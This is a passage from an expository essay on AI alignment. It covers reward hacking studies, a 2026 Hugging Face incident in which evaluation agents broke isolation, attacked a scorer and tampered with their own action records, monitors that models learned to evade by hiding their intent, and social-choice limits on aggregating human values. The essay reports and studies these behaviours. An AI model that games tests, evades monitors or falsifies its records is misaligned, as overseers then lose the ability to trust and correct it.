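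Thaman also compares DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and the same initial training. Developers then trained V3 mainly to imitate examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was 0.6% and R1-Zero's was 13.9%, or 1 and 25 exploits in 180 tasks each if every task in Thaman's multi-task chains counts once. The models differ in all their later training, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap reinforcement learning caused.

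Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues repeated the comparison with four pairs of models, before and after reinforcement learning in step-by-step reasoning. Some of their eight settings didn't involve code. In one of these, a customer-service model could protect its rating by sending the feedback link less often to angry customers. In all four pairs, the trained model gamed its specification more often, by between 32% and 170%. On average, the rate roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others. This fits the idea that models learn to game specifications where developers train them with automatic tests. But part of the increase may come from greater ability, because the untrained models struggled with some of the harder settings and couldn't have cheated even by accident. Gui likewise argues that models learned their shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer,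 but he observed finished models, not their training.

Together, this evidence supports the view that a faulty training objective is the main cause, and it is better than the evidence METR had in 2025. None of it shows what training rewarded in any particular commercial model.

Evidence is mixed on whether telling a model not to cheat helps. When METR told o3 to solve a task the intended way, or not to cheat, it made almost no difference. o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs when METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues substantially reduced cheating, but did not eliminate it, by telling models not to exploit specific features of the environment. Naming the exploit may work better than a general appeal to honesty, but differences in the models and tasks could also explain the results.

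Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows that a small change in wording can matter. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, and instructions that forbade cheating. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Among agents that had no teammates' work to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The rule against cheating still applied, but the added sentence described the proxy, and many agents followed the proxy instead.

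Vaid's instructions were arguably badly specified, since they contained a rule and a criterion that conflicted, but the wording can't fully explain why some models broke the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 received the same material and followed the rule every time. Even when it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Something about how developers trained the models must therefore matter too. Vaid warns against reading much into the ranking, because another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did.

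Reward hacking also makes the measurements people use to judge AI systems less reliable. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

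### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the largest case of this kind that outsiders have investigated. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with agents it meant to keep isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 later joined the attack.

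Many of the agents that began looking for a way to cheat had a task that was impossible to pass honestly, which the evaluation's builders had included by mistake. The agents set out to find a general method for fooling the automated scorer, and METR concluded that the attack grew out of this effort. The attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that learning how the scorer worked was also the most common reason agents gave for joining in.

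Within hours, the agents had a way to produce the expected answers, but they kept going. They had concluded from a paper about the evaluation that the scorer would also check whether they had reached the answer properly. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check. So the agents had a stricter and more accurate idea of what the evaluators wanted than the scorer enforced, and they treated it as an obstacle. They looked for ways to make improper solutions look legitimate, including by tampering with the records of their own actions. This is the same pattern as o3's "no" on a much larger scale, and ignorance of the intention explains very little of it.

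The scorer's flaws gave the agents the opportunity, but a score in an evaluation doesn't train them, so the habit must have come from somewhere else. Greenblatt mentions that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If those agents earned reward that way, the training objective was at fault and the incident is a specification error with very large consequences. The investigators couldn't test this because the earlier incidents were outside the scope of their investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI, had about 1,300 transcripts, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable.

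### Better feedback

The obvious way to fix a bad score is to replace it with a better one, such as a reward model trained on human feedback (RLHF). RLHF would probably have prevented the shakes, but a system can optimise the reward model past the point where further optimisation helps, as in the 2023 experiments.

Developers can add a judge that looks for cheating and penalises it. METR cautions against this because it penalises only the cheating that the judge detects. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect reward hacking by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor part of the training reward and optimised strongly, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention to cheat. METR suggests using the monitor's findings to repair the scoring function instead. This removes the reward for the exploit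 without teaching the model to hide it, although it can only fix exploits that somebody has found.

Feedback can also reinforce only what a system tries. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in simple text worlds with a visible score and a hidden one that recorded whether they met a safety objective. Leading models got good visible scores but bad hidden ones. Further reinforcement learning, on smaller models, didn't correct this. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before they had tried the safe one. In one world, a model got a good hidden score only because it had misunderstood its surroundings, so even good results need checking.

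Some developers hope to make a model's character robust enough to withstand flawed rewards. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested this on an open model, gpt-oss-20b. The experimenters trained versions of it to hold to a described character, then trained them in coding environments that rewarded cheating. The character training did not prevent reward hacking. The test covered only one small model, and Claude Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's experiments suggests that some kind of training can do better.

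All these methods assume that the people or judges giving feedback share one target and that it doesn't change. If so, two contradictory judgments of the same set of options mean that someone made a mistake, and collecting more judgments will average the mistake out. But people who actually disagree about the target can give the same contradictory feedback.

### Treating the objective as evidence

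A different approach is for the system to doubt its objective. In inverse reward design, the system treats the objective that it received as evidence about what the developer wanted, and considers the circumstances in which the developer wrote it. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(U \mid R) \propto P(R \mid U)\,P(U).$$

Here $P(U)$ is how plausible $U$ was as a target beforehand, and $P(R \mid U)$ is how likely a developer who wanted $U$ would have been to write the score $R$, given the cases they had in mind.

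Suppose the meal assistant's developer tested the calorie score only on ordinary dinners. The family may care only about calories, or it may also care about pleasure. The score works well enough for ordinary dinners either way, so the developer would probably have written it in both cases, and it doesn't show which hypothesis is true. Suppose ordinary dinners are worth 8 on either hypothesis, while shakes are worth 10 if only calories matter and −10 if pleasure matters too. An assistant that takes the score literally orders the shakes, because 10 is more than 8. An assistant that gives each hypothesis a probability of one half values the shakes at 0 and orders dinner. It would need to be more than 90% sure that only calories matter before it chose the shakes, and asking Ruth would be better than guessing.

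Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea to a continuing relationship. It describes a game in which a person and a machine both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine therefore does best by watching, asking and accepting correction, and the person has reason to teach it. Großmann notes that this approach avoids fixing the target in advance, but that behaviour is incomplete evidence of what someone intends.

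In both methods, the uncertainty is about a single, fixed utility function. Evidence about it accumulates, and an observation from January counts as much in June. If the evidence came from both Ruth and Daniel, the assistant could end up confident about tastes that neither of them has. Both methods also require the true utility function to be on the list of possibilities. If nobody included pleasure among the things that a family might want from dinner, no amount of evidence will add it, and the attribute that was missing from the score is now missing from the list.

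A more basic problem is that both methods assume the machine will act on its best estimate of the target. They would have helped the CoastRunners player, which lacked information about the target, but they would do much less for o3 or the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which seem to have had a good enough estimate already.

### Correcting and limiting the system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose letting the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because a robot might destroy a great deal between two reviews for a tiny improvement in the proxy, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it takes from an omitted attribute only what it can use for the proxy, and that it works slowly relative to the time between reviews. Under these assumptions, each period leaves things better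 than before if the person always puts the attributes that currently matter most into the proxy.

The household's 10 units show why speed matters. At (1, 9), an extra unit of food is worth about three times as much as an extra unit of taste, so quantity belongs in the proxy. If somebody reviews the plan after every 2 units the assistant moves, it goes to (3, 7) and then (5, 5), where an extra unit of either is worth the same and the reviewer stops it. If the first review comes after 6 units, the assistant overshoots to (7, 3), where the true value is 4.38 instead of 4.47. If nobody reviews the plan until the assistant has finished, it reaches (10, 0), which is worse than where it began.

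Periodic correction requires less foresight than writing a complete objective, because the reviewer only has to notice what has become scarce, not list everything that matters. This works because $U$ stays the same at every review. The proxy changes because circumstances have changed, and each new proxy is a better guide to the same target. If the reviewer's own wishes had changed between reviews, the update would look the same.

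Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not interfere with the reviews, and the Hugging Face agents' efforts to tamper with their records show that this can't be taken for granted. Vaid's results give a reason to correct early as well. An AI reviewer caught all but one of 172 cheats, but 172 agents later saw a cheat in the shared record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of them cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when no one answered a single cheater, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the tests had accepted the cheat, most agents cheated despite a warning.

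Developers can leave the objective as it is and restrict how hard or how widely a system pursues it. The theoretical version forbids the assistant from changing anything the proxy leaves out. Suppose the household starts at (1, 4), with 5 units unspent. If the assistant must leave taste at 4, it can only spend the 5 units on food, which takes the household to (6, 4) and raises the true value from 3 to 4.45. Under this restriction, every gain in the proxy also raises the true value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, combining the restriction with regular reviews leads to the best possible state. They also concede that it is hard to tell an assistant to leave alone the many things that nobody has listed.

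In practice, developers limit what a system can reach. When Thaman closed off the shortcuts in the benchmark, such as access to files that the task didn't need, the exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%, and the models completed as many tasks as before. In Gui's experiment, the models searched for the official fix, but the sandbox contained them. OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be isolated, but their isolation failed. Closing known gaps doesn't change the system's tendencies, so it can still exploit gaps that the developer has missed.

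These limits require the least agreement about the target, since we can stop an assistant from emptying the bank account without knowing exactly what the family wants from dinner. But people still have to agree on what the system should leave alone. Keeping taste at 4 protects the family only if they were content with 4, and an assistant that may never change the things its objective omits can't fix those things either.

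## Value disagreement: people want different things from the same system

A value disagreement is the conflict that would remain if the meal assistant had complete, accurate information about what Ruth, Daniel and Leo each want and why, and its developer could write a flawless objective for any target. The shakes would disappear, but Ruth and Daniel would still want incompatible dinners.

If the three of them ate separately, most of the conflict would disappear, though Ruth might still object to bacon in the fridge. Different wishes conflict only when a system has to do one thing for everybody, or when what it does for one person affects another.

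### What people disagree about

Some of the remaining conflicts are about facts. Daniel thinks Leo needs meat to regain weight, and Ruth thinks beans would work just as well. The assistant can't tell who is right just from knowing what they believe, but a dietitian might be able to. They both want Leo to get well, so whoever turned out to be wrong would have a reason to give way.

People can also share a value and apply it differently. Gabriel cites a review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents on AI ethics. They found that the documents converged on five principles, including justice and fairness, but differed on what the principles mean and whom they apply to. One person may think fairness only requires a system's procedures to be free of harmful bias, while another may think it also covers who gains and who loses from the technology, which calls for a very different system. In the household,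 everyone may want to split the grocery bill fairly, but Leo, who eats least, thinks that means dividing it by how much each person eats, while Daniel thinks it means dividing it into equal thirds.

Even if Ruth and Daniel agreed on every fact about Leo's health, they could differ over whether a longer life is worth a duller diet. A dietitian can't settle that disagreement, because it is about ultimate values. Ruth's objection to eggs is partly about whose interests count, because she includes the hens. Developers can settle that question without noticing. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, notes that learning objectives from human guidance pools the preferences of people who exist now, which may leave out future people.

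People who agree about what would be best can still dispute who gets to decide, and knowing what everyone wants doesn't settle whose wishes a system should follow. In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, Baum (2025) imagines that Peter asks an AI assistant to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant for their anniversary. The assistant gets the table, but perhaps by bribing the staff or threatening the shift manager. Peter is the natural judge of whether he got the booking he wanted. But even if he approves of the threat, the manager has a complaint, and so may other diners who wanted the table. Developers and governments also claim a say over such systems. Gabriel argues that governing a territory doesn't in itself give anyone the right to determine how AI is used there, because even a widely supported practice can be oppressive.

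Many conflicts don't involve moral beliefs. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop's recommendation system that leads a customer, late at night, to buy clearance holiday goods that she later returns. The shop wants to move its stock and the customer wants to avoid impulse buying. Their interests conflict, but they could hold identical views about right and wrong. Gabriel draws on Joshua Greene's work for the opposite case, in which decent people conflict because each acts on a sincere view of what is right. The difference affects which remedies work. A refund may satisfy the customer, but offering Ruth money to put up with the bacon would not address her objection.

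### If everyone accepted the true moral theory

Baum uses a thought experiment to separate moral disagreement from other conflicts. In it, philosophers discover a theory, T, that answers every question of value and morality. Everyone finds it convincing, and engineers easily encode it in AI agents. The Jones family sends one of these agents to do the weekly shopping, and it never comes back. According to T, an agent with no moral standing of its own must always put people in the greatest need ahead of errands for the fairly privileged, so all the agents have left to build wells, distribute medical supplies and weave mosquito nets.

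Because everyone now accepts T, nobody disagrees about ultimate values or about who counts. The agents follow T perfectly, so there is no specification error relative to it either. But the Joneses still have no groceries. Since they accept T, they presumably believe the agent did the right thing, but they still wanted the groceries. People's interests can therefore conflict even when neither side thinks the other is wrong.

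Even if people agreed about morality, an agent's actions could still conflict with law or custom. Assassinating a tyrant might be morally permissible but illegal, and staring at birds during a conversation might offend someone without harming them. Baum calls this *normative pluralism*, meaning that morality, law, custom and the user's intentions are separate sources of requirements, and agreement about one doesn't remove the others. People would also still disagree about facts, such as which village most needs a well.

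The story depends on T being very demanding. A true moral theory might let people keep some of their resources for their own lives, and an agent could then follow it and still buy the Joneses' bread. Baum accepts this possibility and doubts that morality obviously requires people to be saints. But a more lenient theory would only reduce the conflict. If two families wanted the agent on the same afternoon and the theory permitted either errand, it wouldn't settle which family should have the agent.

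### If one side is simply wrong

Moral realists believe in moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. On this view, if Ruth and Daniel disagree about whether eating eggs is wrong, at least one of them is mistaken, just as if they disagreed about the height of a mountain. The solution would then be to find the moral truth and encode it. Gabriel reports that some authors hope to do this after a period of "long reflection", perhaps with help from more powerful AI.

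Gabriel doubts that any existing theory contains the whole truth, because the main candidates in Western philosophy either have strongly counterintuitive implications or leave too much undecided. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, he also argues that reasonable people hold different beliefs about value, and that even if somebody found the true theory, evidence and reasoning alone would be unlikely to persuade them all. Anyone who built the theory into AI would be imposing it on people who reject it, which he warns could lead to domination when the technology is powerful.

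The realist can answer that "imposing values is wrong" is itself a moral claim and might be false. That is a fair point, since Gabriel's argument starts from the conviction that people are free and equal. But being right about the eggs doesn't by itself entitle Ruth to change the settings on an assistant that Daniel also pays for, just as knowing the best route doesn't entitle a passenger to grab the wheel. There may be a moral fact about who is entitled to act, but Ruth and Daniel can disagree about that too, and somebody has to decide what the assistant orders in the meantime.

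Realism may therefore change how the dispute should end, but the dispute still meets the definition of value disagreement. Even if the assistant knew exactly what Ruth and Daniel believe, including the mistaken belief, they would still want different dinners.

### Three dinners and no winner

Voting can fail even when everyone's wishes are clear. Suppose the household is choosing between lentils, noodles and steak for dinner. Ruth ranks lentils first, noodles second because they contain a little egg, and steak last. Daniel prefers lentils to noodles for the protein.

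| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Lentils | Noodles | Steak |
| Daniel | Steak | Lentils | Noodles |
| Leo | Noodles | Steak | Lentils |

Ruth and Daniel prefer lentils to noodles, so lentils beat noodles by two votes to one. Noodles beat steak with votes from Ruth and Leo, and steak beats lentils with votes from Daniel and Leo. The majority preferences form a cycle, although each person's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) works through the same pattern with three voters.

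If the assistant held two votes in turn, whoever set the order could choose the meal. Starting with lentils against noodles leads to steak, noodles against steak leads to lentils, and steak against lentils leads to noodles.

Larger groups can have the same problem. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) gives an example in which 30% of the people giving feedback rank three outputs in the order 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and the remaining 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. A majority then prefers output 1 to output 2 (55%), output 2 to output 3 (75%), and output 3 to output 1 (70%). If "what the group wants" means what a majority prefers, this group has no best output, no matter how carefully we measure its members' views.

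This is a problem for RLHF, because a reward model gives each output a single number. If lentils score higher than noodles and noodles higher than steak, lentils must score higher than steak. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. It also proves that, with at least three people giving feedback, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of possible responses grows.

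That second result assumes that people form rankings according to the Luce model, in which each response has a fixed weight. A person's first choice is a random draw with odds proportional to the weights, the second is a draw from the responses that are left, and so on. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often cycles occur among real people, whose preferences are usually less random than in this model. A cycle might also involve only poor responses, in which case one good response could still beat all the others. Liu and colleagues show that, in their model, such a winner also becomes unlikely, though more slowly. With three people, the probability that any response beats all the rest falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of responses.

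Cycles can't occur among an odd number of voters if the options can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that no arrangement of the options makes the rankings in Condorcet's paradox single-peaked. Nobody with single-peaked preferences would rank the middle option last, but each of the three dinners is somebody's last choice. If the household were only arguing about how spicy to make the noodles, a majority vote would probably work.

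### What the impossibility theorems prove

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings could avoid the trouble. He considered an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision or ranking, and set five conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
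- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group ranking.
- No single person's strict preferences always prevail.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting breaks the second condition at Ruth's table. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second would avoid the cycle, but all three dinners would tie on three points. In other cases, this method breaks the last condition. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) mentions the huge literature on what weakening Arrow's conditions makes possible.

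Mishra applies the theorem to RLHF and concludes that no unique voting rule can align AI while treating everyone who gives feedback equally. The theorem shows only that every rule breaks at least one condition for some possible rankings. It doesn't show that all rules are equally bad or that the troublesome rankings will occur. For example, a rule for dividing a pie among selfish people doesn't have to handle someone who wants a smaller slice. The limit isn't specific to AI either, since a family with no AI assistant faces it too. Mishra's request that developers disclose their voting rules is better supported, because different rules can produce different models from the same feedback.

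Mishra also uses a theorem published by Amartya Sen in 1970, which shows that two modest requirements can conflict. The first is that a group never chooses an option when everyone prefers the same alternative to it, and the second is that at least two people each have some private matter on which their own preference decides. Mishra's example, in which two people rank three statements about whether a political party is fascist, doesn't produce this conflict. The statement "not fascist" respects both private choices, and there is no other statement that both people prefer to it.

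Sen's original story, about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, works as well with the last rasher of bacon. Ruth would most like nobody to eat it, but would rather eat it herself than watch Daniel enjoy it. Daniel would most like Ruth to eat it, since he thinks it would do her good, but would rather eat it himself than waste it. If each person decides what they themselves eat, "nobody" beats "Ruth" because Ruth prefers it, and "Daniel" beats "nobody" because Daniel prefers it. But both prefer "Ruth" to "Daniel", so every option loses to another.

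The conflict arises because Ruth and Daniel care about what is on each other's plates. Sen showed that no rule can guarantee both requirements for every possible set of preferences. When people don't mind what others do in private, a rule may be able to respect everyone's private choices. Mishra therefore goes too far in inferring from the theorem that any AI built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some way.

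Eckersley sets Arrow's theorem aside, attributing it to two constraints that may not apply to AI systems. The first is that nobody can compare preferences between people, and the second is that people need a reason to report their preferences honestly. The second isn't among Arrow's five conditions. The first matters more, because Arrow used only rankings and thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents his theorem as showing the stark consequences of that assumption.

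Suppose the household scores each dinner out of ten. Ruth gives lentils 10, noodles 4 and steak 0. Daniel gives steak 10, lentils 5 and noodles 0. Leo gives noodles 10, steak 7 and lentils 0. The totals are 17 for steak, 15 for lentils and 14 for noodles, so steak wins and there is no cycle. But Ruth may say that her objection is moral and theirs are matters of taste, so her points should count double. The totals would then be 25 for lentils, 18 for noodles and 17 for steak. Using scores avoids Arrow's result but creates a new disagreement about how to compare them. An AI system might measure the strength of each person's preferences more accurately than a questionnaire could, but someone would still have to decide how Ruth's points compare with Daniel's.

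Eckersley is more worried by theorems from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes and levels of well-being. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that any complete ranking of populations implies at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. One is the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population of very happy people, there is a better one that is much larger and whose members have lives barely worth living. The principles that rule out these conclusions form a cycle, as the majority votes did, but a single person could hold all of them. Ruth could face this conflict even if she lived alone, so it isn't a value disagreement between people. Eckersley argues that learning the objective from human choices wouldn't help either, because the supervisors' choices would contain the same conflict.

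He proposes that a system should instead be uncertain about its objective, and he calculates how uncertain it has to be. Suppose one principle ranks A above B, a second ranks B above C, and a third ranks C above A. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of them. If the system spreads its confidence over several rankings, its probabilities of breaking each principle must add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is a third or more. For a cycle of $n$ principles, at least one is $1/n$ or more. Similarly, if the assistant picks a ranking of the three dinners at random, whatever odds it uses, there will be at least one majority that it overrules a third of the time or more.

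### How much do people disagree?

The theorems show what can go wrong when people disagree, but not how much they do. Kierans and colleagues measure misalignment in a group as the probability that two members picked at random have incompatible goals. Suppose that 100 people must share one menu, and that 60 want it vegan and 40 want meat. There are 2,400 ways to pair a vegan with a meat-eater, out of 4,950 possible pairs:

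$$\frac{2 \times 60 \times 40}{100 \times 99} \approx 0.485$$

In a very large group, a 60/40 split between two incompatible goals scores 0.48. An even split scores about 0.5, the maximum for two goals, and a 90/10 split scores about 0.18. A 60/40 split therefore scores nearly as high as an even one, although a vote would produce a clear winner. With $k$ incompatible goals, the maximum rises to $(k-1)/k$.

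The measure can account for how much people care. Each person has a weight from 0 to 1, and each conflict is multiplied by the geometric mean of the two people's weights. If the 40 meat-eaters have a weight of 1 and the 60 vegans have a weight of 0.25, the score halves to about 0.24. Swapping the weights would give the same score, so it can't show whether the minority feels more strongly than the majority, which many people would want to know before outvoting the minority.

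Kierans and colleagues also count AI systems as members of the group. In their shop example, the group is a customer, the retailer and the recommendation system. The group scores 0.09 for groceries and 0.42 for household goods, based on weights and degrees of conflict that the researchers chose for illustration. Part of the household goods score comes from a conflict between the retailer's goal of moving stock and the system's goal of maximising the value of each checkout. That looks more like a specification error than a disagreement between people. Measuring value disagreement alone would require leaving the system out of the group.

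For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose the best of four answers to each. For most requests, two of the answers represented opposite ends of a scale of values, either from traditional and religious to secular values or from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. A third answer was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default.

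In all five countries the average participant was close to balanced, but a substantial share of participants fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. A system tuned to the national average would therefore not fit many people in every country. The researchers also gave the requests to 21 language models. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expression side, compared with only 41% of the human scores. The models leaned the same way less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some leaned the other way in Hindi. Another AI model did the scoring and was 80% to 91% accurate on answers that the researchers had already labelled.

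These results show that people prefer different answers, but these differences aren't always value disagreements in the sense used here. One user can get a religious reply to a message about grief and another a secular one, without either objecting to the other's reply. These preferences conflict if a developer has to pick one default for everybody, or if people object to what the system tells others. Some of the variation between people may also be due to chance, because each person's position on a scale depends on a small number of choices.

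Surveys of this kind can also miss disagreement when the options are too alike. Language models usually write the answers that people compare, and in 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four from the same model contained no traditional answer, or none that emphasised security. Someone who would have preferred such an answer has to choose another, and the data record that choice as their preference. Zhang and colleagues got more varied sets by asking a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. On average, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. They used this approach to build a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. For more than 2,500 of the requests, at least ten people judged the same answers.

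## Responses to disagreement: aggregate, separate or agree on a procedure

Even if Zhang and colleagues' survey had no errors, a chatbot's developer would still have to choose whose wishes the default answer should follow. RLHF can hide this choice because, as Vincent Conitzer and colleagues explain in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, it treats differences between people as noise around a single true reward function. Suppose 100 people each compare a vegan menu with a meat one, and 60 choose the vegan menu. The reward model learns to score the vegan menu somewhat higher. It would learn the same scores if 60 people always chose vegan and 40 never did, or if all 100 chose vegan 60% of the time. More comparisons of this kind would make the 60% more precise, but the developer would still have to decide what to do if 40 people disliked every vegan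 dinner.

Developers can combine people's preferences under an openly chosen rule, give different people different systems or answers, or look for principles and procedures that people can accept despite their disagreement.

### Choosing the rule openly

Training a reward model on feedback from people who disagree already aggregates their preferences, but by a rule that nobody chose. Conitzer and colleagues propose making the aggregation explicit. The developer would have a jury rank several responses, combine the rankings by a stated rule, and train the reward model on the combined ranking instead of one evaluator's.

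They also suggest training a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response. The developer could then simulate a panel that represents everyone the system affects, and combine the predicted ratings. The panel could also vote on candidate answers to each question. This would depend on accurate predictions, which could be difficult because people like Ruth and Daniel could have the same age, income and address and still want different dinners.

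These proposals are untested and leave the choice of rule open. That choice can decide the outcome, as Conitzer and colleagues show with an example of 23 people and three options.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three voting methods that count everybody equally pick three different winners here. The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant-runoff voting removes the option with the fewest first choices, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which forms a cycle. The method drops the narrowest of these results, A's win over B, and B comes first.

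One way to choose between rules is to ask which conditions they should meet. Großmann cites a 2024 paper by Ge and colleagues, which shows that standard methods of turning people's preferences into a reward function can violate basic consistency conditions. Conitzer and colleagues discuss independence of clones, a condition that seems especially relevant to chatbots. Clones are options so alike that everybody ranks them next to each other. Adding a clone of one option shouldn't change whether a different option wins.

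The Borda count fails this test. Suppose Daniel and Leo prefer steak to lentils, and Ruth prefers lentils. With two options and one point for a first choice, steak wins by two points to one. Now the assistant lists lentils three times, with a bay leaf, with thyme and plain. Everyone likes the bay-leaf version best, and nobody has changed their mind about steak. With four options, a first choice earns three points, a second two and a third one. The bay-leaf lentils now win with seven points, three from Ruth and two each from Daniel and Leo, while steak gets six. Each extra lentil dish gives the bay-leaf lentils three more points, because all three people rank them above the new dish, but gives steak only two.

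Conitzer and colleagues note that some standard forms of RLHF implicitly use the Borda count. In RLHF the options are often a language model's own answers, many of which are nearly the same, so a type of answer could gain an advantage just because the model writes it often. Instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs pass the clone test, which is a reason to prefer them when near-copies are common.

A different problem with averaging is that one group can get its way every time. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton's *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* describes a proposal for self-driving cars that fits a simple formula to each person's answers to moral dilemmas and then averages the formulas. Suppose 60% of people give some consideration a weight of 1 and 40% give it a weight of −1. The average is 0.2, so the majority gets its way in every case that depends on that consideration alone. If the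 minority cares twice as much, with weights of −2, the average is −0.2 and the minority wins all of those cases.

Averages also reward exaggeration. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6, so the average is 5. If the first person reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to the 3 they wanted. The median, or middle rating, is 6 either way, so someone who only wants to move that response's score towards their own view gains nothing by exaggerating.

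The protection is weaker when several options compete. The household's ratings from the previous section give steak a median of 7, lentils 5 and noodles 4, so steak wins. Ruth honestly rates noodles at 4 and steak at 0. If she rates noodles at 10 instead, their median rises to 10 and they win, which she prefers. Conitzer and colleagues cite the general result that every reasonable voting rule sometimes gives people a reason to vote dishonestly.

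People can also try to influence the result from outside the rule, for example by voting online from several accounts. Seth Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people might manipulate a society's overall values to bias the AI systems that follow them.

### Whether aggregation avoids the moral question

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) argues that aggregating people's preferences still requires moral commitments, because somebody has to decide who has standing, how to measure their preferences and which rule combines them. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Seth Baum, 2020) makes the same objection and adds that designers must settle these questions at the start rather than leave them to the AI.

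Baum and Slavkovik point out that even a single person has to combine conflicting considerations. They imagine a content-moderation agent deciding whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", the photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. A rule that protects children favours removing the post, while preserving a historical document and access to a public-domain image both favour leaving it up. If the agent counts the considerations in favour of each option, the post stays up by two to one. If a single consideration against an option is enough to rule it out, neither option is acceptable, because removing the post suppresses a historical document and leaving it up conflicts with the rule.

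The platform could ask its users to vote instead. Each user would have to weigh the same considerations, and the result wouldn't show how they weighed them. A vote may be a good way to decide, but it replaces one person's moral judgement with many people's judgements and a further judgement about how to combine them.

This is a fair objection to a developer who presents an averaged reward model as simply "what people want". It applies less to Conitzer and colleagues, who ask openly whose feedback should count and how to combine it. They also suggest treating moral principles as the voters, with people using each principle to rate the responses. Moving the moral question can also make it easier to answer. Ruth and Daniel may never agree about eggs, but they could still agree to take turns choosing dinner. And if the developer publishes the rule, people can at least object to it.

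### Different systems for different people

If everyone eats separately, the household doesn't need a common ranking. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who split up and go to different restaurants instead of forcing a minority to eat somewhere they really dislike. Developers could group people in advance, for instance by country, or collect feedback first and then group people who want similar things. The second approach fits Zhang and colleagues' survey better, because the survey found people with very different values in every country it covered.

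In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways that a system might accommodate differences.

- An *Overton pluralistic* system gives one answer that covers the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.
- A *steerably pluralistic* system can take on a particular perspective when someone asks for it.
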